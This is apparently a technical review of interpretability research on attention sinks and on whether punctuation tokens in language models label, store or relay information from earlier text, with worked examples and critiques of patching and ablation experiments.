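| First layer, queries and keys | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| First layer, values | (0, 0), (0, −1) | 1 |
| Second layer, queries and keys | (0, b), (0, d) | 1 |
| Second layer, values | keeps only the first coordinate | 1 |

The entry b adds a term that depends on the last number, but this term grows more slowly than the d term and has no effect in the limit. Even the first matrix could have rank one, because the solution still works without the xᵢxₖ term in the logits. So a model can catch, tag and retrieve a group using one direction for each step, and use the rest of its capacity for other things.

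*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* concludes that the mechanism is necessary for this kind of task, but its proof only shows that particular weights work, which establishes that labels are sufficient. Other solutions exist, at least when T and t are fixed. For example, the separator could store the mean of the numbers before it, without labeling any tokens, and the last position could compute the mean of all the numbers and subtract the contribution of the earlier ones. For 10, 20, separator, 2, 4, 6, the overall mean is 8.4 and the earlier mean is 15, so the result is (5 × 8.4 − 2 × 15) / 3 = 4, which is correct.

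The final version of *Attention Sinks* makes the more modest claim in its abstract that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model is trained on that problem. Its emergence in training is useful evidence, since training might never find a solution built by hand.

### A worked example

Take the same sequence and set s = 12, b = 0 and d = 1, without the xᵢxₖ part of the first layer's logits. The last position, which holds the number 6, then attends as follows:

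| Token | Label after the first layer | Logit in the second layer | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Separator | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 11 | 121 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 11 | 121 | 0.333 |

The output is 4.00 to two decimal places. To check that the labels determine which numbers enter the average, we can edit them between the two layers and leave everything else alone:

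| Edit | What the model averages | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6 | 4.00 |
| Give 20 the label | 20, 2, 4, 6 | 7.99 |
| Remove the label from 2 | 4, 6 | 5.00 |
| Remove the label from 6 | all six tokens, with the separator as 0 | 7.00 |

The last edit has a different effect because 6 is also the token that attends. Its query contains its label, so the head attends more to tokens in the same group. Without the label, the query is zero and the head attends to all tokens equally. In a language model, a token outside the group could also have a query aligned with u, perhaps because of an instruction to use the passage after the colon.

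### Clusters of tokens in language models

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* looks for labels in language models by plotting token vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. In one prompt, the vectors entering layer 3 form no meaningful clusters. Head 30 in that layer concentrates attention on sinks and produces outputs with a few unusually large values. The tokens then cluster by the sink they attended to.

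The clusters can last through most of the network. One prompt asks the model to reason and contains the phrase "Let's think step by step". A head in layer 3 tags its tokens, and the tags are still visible in the output of a layer 38 head that has a sink on that phrase. In a second prompt with the same phrase, the tags come from layer 5 and the later sink appears in layer 39.

The clusters are absent before the tagging layer, so attention to the sinks plausibly created them. Their presence afterwards is expected, because principal component analysis emphasises large differences, and a few very large values in the label are enough to separate the tokens whether or not any later layer responds to them. The label's persistence is also expected, because the residual stream keeps what a head adds unless a later layer cancels it. A later head can find the group only if the label persists, but the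 plots can't show that any head does find it.

### What a probe can read from a label

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a model's internal vectors. Zhang and colleagues report that probes can extract meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true.

A constant label can't carry this information by itself, because it has the same direction after a true statement as after a false one. But tokens might attend to the sink in different amounts depending on the statement. A single head could then convey one number, but a token receives labels from many heads, each with its own direction. Ten heads that each either attend to the sink or don't give 1,024 combinations. The combination of labels could therefore vary with the content even if the sink's value vectors were constant.

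Alternatively, the separator's value vector may depend on the statement. The separator would then store information about the statement, and the later tokens would receive a copy of it. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could replace the separator's value vector after a true statement with its value vector after a false one. This should change the probe's output only if the separator stores this information.

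Neither case shows that the model uses what the probe finds, because probe accuracy depends on the vectors, not on the weights that read them. In the worked example, a probe could identify the numbers after the separator perfectly from their labels. If we set d to zero, the labels don't change and the probe remains perfect, but the second layer no longer uses the labels and the output changes from 4 to 7.

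Zhang and colleagues also report that in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, the mechanism involves more heads and explains more of the variance in the token vectors. Stronger labels would make it easier for a later layer to select groups, which might help a model keep track of a long chain of steps. The higher share of variance shows that the labels are larger relative to everything else in the residual stream, but it doesn't measure how much the reasoning depends on them.

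Zhang and colleagues also found sinks to be just as prevalent in models with query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before the dot product. A sink in such a model can't rely on an unusually long key, so the finding makes sense if sinks depend mostly on direction. With 128 dimensions per head and no further learned scaling, the logit is about 11.3 times the cosine between the query and the key. A cosine of 0.8 therefore gives a logit of 9.1, which is enough for a sink to receive 90% of the attention when 1,000 other tokens have logits of zero. The normalisation doesn't change value vectors, so it doesn't restrict the label either.

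### Interventions on the mechanism

A direct test would be to subtract aᵢu from the vectors of a group of tokens after the layer that writes it, then measure whether later heads attend to the group less. Adding u to tokens outside the group should make later heads attend to them more, as it did for the number 20.

*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* tests the mechanism less directly, by pruning. It compares SparseGPT, which removes individual weights, with OATS, which approximates each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one. Since the averaging task needs only low-rank matrices, OATS should preserve labels better than SparseGPT. The paper reports that pruning without preserving the low-rank structure disrupts the mechanism and significantly impairs few-shot generalisation, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

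The result fits the account, but both methods changed every linear layer in the model except the embeddings and the output layer. The low-rank parts of these layers' weight matrices probably do many things besides labelling. Few-shot performance therefore depends on something in these parts, and labelling is one possibility.

In *Let That Sink In*, He and Liu (2025) halved the attention to the sink in every layer, which also halved how much of the sink's value each token received. The sink phenomenon disappeared. They infer that later layers direct a token's attention to the sink only after the token has received updates in the sink's direction. On this reading, later layers use the label to determine where the labelled token attends, whereas in the formula for zᵢ the label affects how much attention that token receives.

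However, halving the attention also changes the balance between the sink and the content, so the sink may have disappeared for a reason other than the missing label. Evidence from models that process several kinds of media also seems to point the other way. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* rotated head outputs toward the sink's value direction, so tokens received more of it. If this direction makes tokens attend to the sink, attention to the sink should have risen. Instead it fell, the freed attention went to the image, audio and other media tokens, and performance consistently improved. One explanation is that heads attend to the sink partly to obtain this direction, and need less of the sink once they get the direction from elsewhere. The two experiments used different edits and probably different models, so they don't directly contradict each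 other. Both suggest that later attention responds to the sink's value direction, but neither shows a head using it to pick out a group of tokens.

### Constant contributions in vision transformers

The clearest test of what sinks pass on comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink. A "NOP" (no-op) sink has a value near zero. A "broadcast" sink has a value of ordinary size and adds a shared vector to the tokens that attend to it. The NOP sink corresponds to a resting place, and the broadcast sink corresponds to either a label or a store.

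They sorted the sinks in pretrained models by the length of their values and by whether the head's updates lay mostly along one direction. Then they edited each sink and measured how much the patch vectors in the final layer changed:

| Edit | NOP-like sink | Broadcast-like sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | little change | large change |
| Use a sink's value from another image | little change | fairly small change |
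| Use an ordinary token's value | large change | large change |
| Remove the attention to it | large change | large change |

The broadcast-like sinks behave as labels should. Their contribution matters, but it is largely the same for every image, so it can't carry much information about a particular one. If the sinks stored such information, replacing their value with one from another image should have been much more disruptive.

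This experiment lacks only one part of the labelling account, evidence that the vector selects some patches over others. The edits show that later layers respond to the vector, but it could be acting as a constant bias for all patches. Vision transformers also have no causal mask and no punctuation, so the result may not apply to separators in text.

Another experiment suggests that the shared vector has a use besides letting heads do nothing. When Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates, NOP-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. If sinks existed only to let heads do nothing, gates should have removed both kinds. When the researchers also gave the model a separate pathway for sending a shared vector to all tokens, and penalised attention for doing so, broadcast-like sinks fell to 0.53. This model labelled image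 regions slightly better than the gated one on one dataset (0.217 against 0.216) and clearly better on another (0.610 against 0.595).

### Near-zero values and labels in one model

A separator can have a near-zero value vector in one head and a substantial one in another because each head has its own value matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, a sink's normalised vector has only two large entries, so its value vector is roughly a weighted sum of two rows of the value matrix. That sum is nearly zero if both rows are small or if the weighted rows cancel. Another head in the same layer can have different rows and pass on a long vector from the same token.

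Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, while those in deeper layers had normal value vectors and wrote updates along a single direction. In the smaller DINOv2-L, some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images while neighbouring heads never did.

They also prove how short the value must be for a head to do nothing. Suppose a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

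‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

This holds because the other tokens together contribute at most εV, so they can cancel only that much of the sink's contribution. If the sink receives 90% of the attention and the output is at most 5% of V, the length of the sink's value vector can be at most 17% of V. A head that attends heavily to a sink with a much longer value vector must be adding something to the residual stream.

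A sink with a short value vector can still supply most of a head's output, although that output is small. If the sink's value is a fifth as long as the others and it gets 90% of the attention, it contributes a vector of length 0.18, measured in units of an ordinary value. All the other tokens together contribute at most 0.1. Training may therefore shrink a sink's value considerably and still leave a weak label on the tokens that attend to it.

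*Contribution Weights* (2026) tested whether such short values matter in Llama-8B by gradually scaling the first token's value down to zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily as the value got shorter. According to the paper, the first token's value points against those of content tokens, so it counteracts the small, irrelevant mixture that a nearly idle head still adds. This opposition is mild, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 in the five models that Mudarisov and colleagues measured. The vector could both partly cancel this noise and label the tokens that receive it, and the scaling experiment can't separate the two effects.

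Retrieval also depends on whether different separators provide different labels. The averaging task has only one separator, but a prompt with three worked examples might need three labels. Separators with massive activations are poorly suited to providing distinct labels, because each head gets nearly the same value from all of them. The later sinks that Wong and colleagues followed in DeepSeek-14B have a similar limitation, since layer 22 turned them almost parallel to the BOS token. A head could still distinguish tokens that attended to some sink from tokens that didn't, but it would have difficulty telling the second example from the third.

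Weaker sinks leave more room for distinct labels. If a separator's component in the sink direction is three times as long as the rest of its vector, the rest still makes up a tenth of the squared length after normalisation. A value matrix could remove the sink component and pass on the part that differs between separators. If that part depends only on the symbol, every line break gives the same label. Separators can label the second and third examples differently only if their vectors also contain different information about position or the preceding text.

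## Does a separator store the text that precedes it?

In a decoder, every token can attend to the text before it, so nearly every vector in the middle of a text contains some trace of what came earlier. Finding such a trace at a full stop therefore proves little. Later tokens may never use it, or they may use it and also get the same information straight from the words. These possibilities call for different tests:

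| Claim about the information | Test |
|---|---|
| Present at the separator | A decoder trained on the separator's vector can recover it |
| Used | Swapping in the separator's vector from another text changes the output to match that text |
| Used only through the separator | Changing the earlier words while the separator's vector stays fixed leaves the output alone |

### Sentiment at commas

The idea that models store information at punctuation goes back to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023). They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which two people feel differently about parties, with sentences like "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible." Both people are then invited to a gala, and the story breaks off at "John feels very". To choose between "excited" and "nervous", the model has to retrieve John's attitude,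 not the other person's.

Tigges and colleagues patched the value vectors at chosen tokens with those from a story with the opposite attitudes. They froze the attention weights, so every head attended to each token as much as before and only the content it received changed. They measured the effect with the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one, before it turns scores into probabilities.

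| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma only | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The last row shows that later tokens use the attitude stored at the comma. A constant label couldn't have this effect, because a comma from the other story would carry the same label. The middle row shows that the information doesn't travel only through the comma, since the answer still shifted when the commas kept their original vectors. The two effects add up to the total partly because the attention was frozen. In an ordinary run, heads might attend elsewhere when the comma and the words carry different attitudes.

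One comma mattered about as much as the whole phrase before it, but ordinary nouns can also store information about earlier text. Tigges and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small with prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the second "movie" collected the sentiment.

### Full stops matter more at a distance

Tigges and colleagues then put irrelevant text, such as a remark about John's red hat, between each person's attitude and the end of the story. In these stories each attitude ended in a full stop instead of a comma. They patched the full stops and the phrases before them separately and divided the first effect by the second. If the two effects add up, as they did for commas, the ratio also gives the full stops' share of the total:

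| Irrelevant tokens after each attitude | Ratio of effects, full stops to phrases | Full stops' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

The trend suggests that models rely more on summaries as the original words get farther away. But the ratio can rise either because the full stops contribute more or because the phrases contribute less, and 22 tokens is a short distance for models that read thousands of tokens.

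The same study also tested Pythia-2.8b on real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. It kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Guessing would give 50%. Earlier experiments had identified a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text. Removing this direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, and removing random directions from all tokens changed it by less than 1%.

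Commas thus account for 18 of the 38 points lost, which Tigges and colleagues describe as nearly half. Commas account for only about a quarter of the drop in logit difference, which fell by 71% when the researchers removed the direction everywhere and by 18% when they removed it at commas.

They also replaced each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector, layer by layer. Accuracy fell by 19% and the logit difference by 17%. Averaging preserves whatever is constant across commas, including any label and most of what makes a token a sink, so the loss must come from content that differed between reviews. Averaging also reduced performance no more than removing one direction did, so for this task the commas seem to have stored sentiment and little else. Running the same test on an equal number of ordinary words would make the result more informative.

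Pythia's commas evidently aren't sinks of the kind found in LLaMA2-7B, whose value vectors are nearly constant.

### How much text can one vector hold?

Sentiment is close to a single number, while a useful summary of a sentence would need much more. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of a text one token's vectors contain. They combined the vectors of a single token from all layers into one, passed it through a small network, and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct all the text before that token. Their score for token i is

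Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the combined vector and the w's are the earlier tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction. On Wikipedia text, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, and nouns had some of the highest.

"The" and a comma have little meaning of their own, so their vectors may have more room for earlier text than a noun's, which also has to represent the noun. The score only shows that the information is present. The reconstruction combines all layers, whereas an attention head reads one layer at a time, and the trained copy of the model can fill gaps with plausible text.

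Storing a sentence also requires some way to keep its words in order. If a vector were just the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate models' vectors with a formula that avoids this problem:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each fᵢ is a vector for a word and each rᵢ a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so "cats" as subject and "cats" as object contribute differently. The matrix W and the vector b convert the sum into the model's own coordinates. The formula fitted seven language models closely. When the researchers edited a vector so that "clever" described the lawyer instead of the doctor, the model behaved as if the sentence itself had been changed.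 A single vector at a full stop could therefore hold a structured summary in principle, though the formula's fit doesn't show that full stops hold one.

### Deleting punctuation is a different experiment

Razzhigaev and colleagues also looked for practical consequences by deleting punctuation, articles or common function words (stopwords) from test questions. In one condition, GPT-4o deleted only the stopwords and punctuation it judged safe to remove. They used MMLU, the academic exam, and BABILong-4k, which hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. These are the mean accuracies of their four models:

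| Removed from the text | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stopwords | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Whatever GPT-4o judged safe | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Removing punctuation lowered scores by only 1.1 points on MMLU but by 3.9 on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues take the drops as evidence that models store context in such tokens, but this experiment can't establish that, because deleting a token does much more than remove any context stored in it.

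Deleting a separator and measuring accuracy does not reliably show whether the separator stored the text before it. If the first full stop is deleted from "Mary went to the kitchen. John took the milk.", the sentence boundary becomes harder to detect, every later token moves one position earlier, and the text looks less like the training data. The model may also lose a token that absorbs surplus attention. Any of these changes could reduce accuracy even if the full stop stored nothing. Accuracy could also stay the same even if the full stop did store the preceding text, because the model processes the shortened text from scratch and the next word, "John", can store the information instead.

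Blocking an internal vector avoids most of these problems. The model processes the complete text and computes the vector at the full stop as usual. From a chosen layer onward, the experimenter changes what later tokens receive from it. The words, their positions and everything computed before that layer stay the same.

The GPT-4o condition is also hard to explain by storage alone. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-4o's selective deletion lowered accuracy on BABILong slightly more than deleting all stopwords and punctuation did. If accuracy fell because storage sites disappeared, removing fewer of them should have hurt less. Perhaps GPT-4o made other changes while editing such long texts.

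### Zeroing and swapping full stops, layer by layer

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) intervened on the vectors themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on logic puzzles whose answer is true, false or unknown, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Each model reached at least 93% accuracy.

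One study counted punctuation as necessary in a layer if zeroing the vectors of all full stops and question marks there made accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high after zeroing the vectors of all the other tokens instead. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

Much of GPT-2's result comes from the question mark, which makes it weaker evidence for storage than it sounds. When Chauhan and colleagues tested question marks and full stops separately, the question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers. But it is also the last token of the puzzle, where a decoder forms its answer, so in late layers that position should contain the answer whatever symbol is there. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. They were sufficient on their own in layer 7, which suggests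 that the information needed for the answer can still move from them to the question mark at that point.

Even the finding that GPT-2 needs the full stops doesn't show whether they store the preceding text or only absorb attention. In layer 4, the model answered well when everything except the question mark was zeroed but badly when only the full stops were zeroed, although the second condition left far more information intact. When Chauhan and colleagues started with the question mark alone and restored more and more of the ordinary words, accuracy fell gradually. They suggest that the words dilute the question mark. We would expect the same pattern if the full stops normally drew attention away from the words, since zeroing them could let irrelevant content through.

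Their swapping experiment tests whether a full stop stores the sentence before it. They replaced the vector of the full stop after "Dave is nice" with that of the first full stop in a different puzzle, which followed "Ben is purple". Then they asked the model whether Ben is purple, which it could learn only from the transplanted full stop. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the other puzzle about 20% of the time for swaps in most layers and about 60% for swaps in layer 4. GPT-2's match rate also peaked in layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the sentence stopped having much effect at about the same depth, as if the content had moved from the words to the full stop. Swapping the full stop hardly affected Gemma's answers.

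These results are good evidence of storage in two small models, at least after fine-tuning on puzzles made of very short sentences. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models differ because of their context lengths or because Gemma learned from a larger model. The fine-tuning could also explain the difference. They trained all of GPT-2's weights but only small add-on matrices in the other two, so more of GPT-2 could change as it learned to store facts at full stops.

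### What a line break reveals about the next paragraph

A separator may hold information about the text that comes next as well as the text it closes. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) saved a token's residual vectors from every layer and inserted them into an otherwise blank prompt, at the position of a double line break. The model then generated a continuation without access to the original text. The researchers measured its similarity to the real next paragraph using the cosine between vectors that represent the two texts' meanings.

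In Llama-3.2-3B, the average similarity was 0.43, compared with 0.20 for a blank prompt and 0.50 when the model saw the first five tokens of the real paragraph. A further test used Gemma-2-9B to locate where the information appears. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for tokens before the line break, 0.48 at the line break and 0.65 after it.

So the next topic becomes readable only at the line break, though it could already have been present earlier. A vector from the middle of a sentence mainly leads the model to continue that sentence, which would hide anything it contains about the following paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues partly tested this by replacing a token five positions before the real boundary with a line break. Similarity at that point was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the real boundary. The line break itself can thus make the next topic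 readable earlier, though they conclude that this happens in some cases but not generally.

The topic information at the line break probably comes from the instructions, not from the paragraph before it. In a related test from the same study, the prompt named both topics in advance. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much the model relies on this information when it writes.

### Present at the line break, but often unused

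Rhyme allows a cleaner comparison between what a line break contains and what a model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", followed by a line break. A linear probe on the line break's vector could often predict the rhyming word about eight tokens ahead. It did much better than probes on the first words of the new line, at least in the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

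They then replaced ("patched") the line break's vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, and measured how often the new line followed that rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so 63% of the time when they patched layer 33. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect in any layer, whereas patching the last word of the first line worked throughout. All three models encoded the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B used that encoding to produce the next line.

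Gemma-3-27B also comes closest to using information only through a separator. In its early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme and patching the line break didn't. From around layer 30, patching the line break changed the rhyme and patching the last word made little difference. The estimates are rough, because they average over only five pairs of prompts and the rates for single pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

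Ma and Rui traced much of this transfer to five attention heads. They changed the last word, recorded those heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new line followed the other rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the entire vector. Patching any single head had no measurable effect.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no such effect in open Gemma and Llama models. It tried to change the rhyme by strengthening and suppressing features, which are interpretable components of the model's internal vectors. In one Gemma setup, the intervention gave the target word a probability of 0.457 when applied at the last token of the prompt, but only about 0.00000005 when applied at any of the three line breaks. Results were similar across 444 pairs of rhymes. However, the chosen features directly promote a word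 as the next output, and a plan at a line break might use different features. Ma and Rui's method avoids this weakness by replacing the whole vector.

### A pointer that a few heads carry to a colon

The most detailed account of information reaching a separator comes from a study of a vision-language model. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a different shape. They asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" and ended the prompt with "Answer:", so the model had to produce the letter at the colon.

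They patched vectors between runs with different images and questions, chosen so that each kind of information would produce a different letter. For example, a patch that transferred a pointer to a panel would make the model name the letter at that position in its own image, while one that transferred the finished answer would make it name a letter from the other image. Patching the colon's vector had almost no effect up to layer 20. In layers 23 to 29 it mostly transferred the pointer, and from layer 30 on it transferred the finished answer.

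The model computes the pointer at the word "star", where 16 heads match the word against the image. Another 16, which Gandikota and colleagues call relay heads, then carry it to the colon. When they blocked these heads' attention from the colon to the text, the model kept its correct answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked the same number of random heads. The relay heads were also nearly sufficient. When the researchers planted a different pointer at "star" in one run and let only the relay heads of a second, unmodified run read from it, the second run followed the planted pointer in 89.0% of cases.

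These tests establish that the model uses the pointer and show which heads deliver it. They provide less evidence about whether separators store earlier text, because they block attention from the colon to earlier text, not from later tokens to the colon. The colon is also the last token of the prompt, so any information the answer depends on has to reach that position, and another symbol there might receive it just as well.

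The tokens between "star" and the colon give a fairer test, because several are separators in the middle of the text. When the relay heads could read the other run's values only at "star", the answer moved in 47.3% of cases. This fell to 9.9% for the question mark right after it and to at most 0.2% for every other token, including the line breaks and the marker that ends the user's turn. The question mark resembles the comma after "John hates parties", but it stores far less of what this task needs.

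Blocking tests can also miss a route that matters. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped only the colon from attending to "star", 99.7% of answers survived. When they stopped only the tokens in between, 90.6% survived. Blocking both left 25.3%, about what guessing among four letters would give. The pointer can travel directly or through intermediate tokens, and either route alone is nearly enough. So even if blocking one separator causes no loss, the model may still use it.

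### Commas that record progress through a list

When a shape appears in more than one panel, the same model can also list several letters, as in "K, U, E", and has to keep track of which panels it has covered. Gandikota and colleagues took the vector of the comma after the first letter in one run and copied it into the colon of a second run, which involved different shapes and letters and had not yet written anything. At layer 20, the second run skipped its first matching panel in 91.0% of cases, as if it had already named that panel's letter.

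A further test examined whether the comma's vector, after two letters from panels 2 and 4, meant "two letters written" or "finished up to panel 4". In layers 13 to 18, the patched run mostly behaved as if it had received the count. At layer 20, it continued from the first matching panel after panel 4 in 98.4% of cases. The comma's vector therefore contains a specific fact that depends on the text, and the model uses it to choose the next letter.

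However, each comma seems to compute this record from scratch instead of updating the one at the previous comma. When the researchers filled in two letters out of order and then stopped the latest comma from attending to the earlier letter, the model wrote that letter again in 52.8% of cases, even though the latest comma could still attend to the previous comma.

A separator can summarise the text before it, but a running total that every separator updates in turn can't continue through a long document. What a token computes in one layer can reach other tokens only in a later layer, so each update takes at least one layer. If a comma's record is available at layer 20 of 36, the next comma could use it at layer 21 at the earliest, and the comma after that could use the updated version at layer 22. Such a chain would run out of layers after at most 16 commas.

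## Does the separator before an answer decide what the model recalls?

A decoder predicts each next token from the residual vector at the current one. If a prompt ends in "France →", the first token of the answer comes from the vector at the arrow. A separator there can shape the answer through the information it has gathered, even if no later token attends to it. Gathering information is easy to confuse with receiving attention from other tokens, and the two seem to have been confused in one recent experiment.

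### The function token hypothesis

Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) argue in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that punctuation marks and words such as "the" and "of" steer what a model recalls throughout a text. They call these function tokens and all others content tokens. They hypothesize that a function token activates the context features that best predict the next token. Training pushes the model to do this because the hardest predictions come right after function tokens.

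They separated the two groups by frequency. Starting with the most common token in a large training corpus, they added tokens until the set covered 40% of all occurrences, which took 122 tokens. The comma, "the" and the full stop are the most common. The set also includes line breaks and the colon, but it has words like "people", "time" and "said" too, so the results concern very frequent tokens in general, not just separators.

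They ran Gemma2-9B on 10,000 documents, or about five million tokens, to see which tokens activate which features. To find the features, they decomposed the model's vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of about a million. They linked a token to a feature if the token activated it at least once.

| Tokens | Features reached in layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
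|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

Frequent tokens have far more chances to activate a feature, which may inflate these shares. If a feature has the same 1 in 100,000 chance of being active at every token occurrence, a token that occurs 100,000 times has a 63% chance of activating it at least once, while a token that occurs 100 times has a 0.1% chance. The graph could therefore look much the same even if full stops had no special role. A fairer comparison would use equally many occurrences of each token.

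The gap between frequent and rare tokens also widened during training in a two-layer model that the researchers trained themselves. Frequency alone can't explain this, because token frequencies stayed the same. However, the researchers lowered the autoencoder's penalty on active features from 10 at the early checkpoint to 2.5 at the late one to keep reconstruction quality comparable. A lower penalty lets each token activate more features, which may explain part of the change.

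The case studies are closer to a test of recall. One prompt asked the chat version of Gemma2-9B to name the capital of Russia in Chinese. A feature for speaking Chinese became active at the word "Chinese", and a feature for Russia became active at "Russia". Both then became active again at function tokens, including the colon and the line break. When the prompt named the UK instead, the same tokens activated a feature for the UK.

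Zhang and colleagues then added features to the vector at the final line break of other prompts. The model normally answers "Japan" to "Where is Mount Fuji?" Adding the Chinese feature made it give that answer in Chinese. Adding the Russia feature made it answer "Russia", and adding the Chinese and UK features together made it name the UK in Chinese. When the prompt asked for a university, the Russia feature made the model name Moscow State University, so the feature affects which related fact the model recalls and doesn't simply make it output one fixed word.

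But this line break is the last token of the prompt, so the result has the same weakness as the question mark result in the logic puzzles. The researchers also chose these features by searching for ones that worked at that position. They didn't compare the line break with a content word in the same place, so the experiment shows that the last position controls the answer, but not that function tokens control it especially well.

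### Do the hardest predictions follow function tokens?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the part of the hypothesis about training. They trained two models on 627 billion tokens and grouped the prediction loss by the types of the current and next token.

| Current token | Next token | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Content | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Content | Content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
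| Function | Function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content | Function | 1.90 | 1.64 |

A loss of 4.27 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1.4%, compared with 4.6% for a loss of 3.08. So content tokens are harder to predict after function tokens. This is probably partly because content tokens include word fragments, and the second half of a name is easy to guess from the first.

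Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting content tokens after function tokens dominates training. That doesn't follow from the table, which gives the average loss per token, not each group's share of the total loss. We can work out what the shares would have to be. A text switches from function to content tokens as often as it switches back. If a fraction x of all neighbouring pairs goes from function to content, another x goes from content to function, 0.4 − x stays within function tokens and 0.6 − x stays within content tokens.

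With the 8B model's losses, function-to-content pairs contribute more than any other group once x exceeds 0.25. They contribute over half of the total loss only if x exceeds 0.34, which would mean that a content token follows at least 86% of function tokens. The paper doesn't report x. Moving from the smaller to the larger model reduced the loss on content tokens by 0.61, whether they followed function tokens or other content tokens.

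### Patching the task at the final arrow

The causal evidence is better for one separator, the arrow in a prompt made of pairs. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that a model compresses the example pairs into a single "task vector" at the final arrow, then applies it to the query. For "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the vector would encode something like "name the colour", and the model would apply it to "Corn".

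In an ordinary run, the arrow can attend to both the query and the examples in every layer, so the two steps can't be separated. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran the examples with a stand-in query, such as "Plum", and saved the arrow's residual vector partway through the network. Then they gave the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved vector. The examples could affect the answer only through that vector.

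They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The task vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was only 10% to 20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
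| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Letter to the previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

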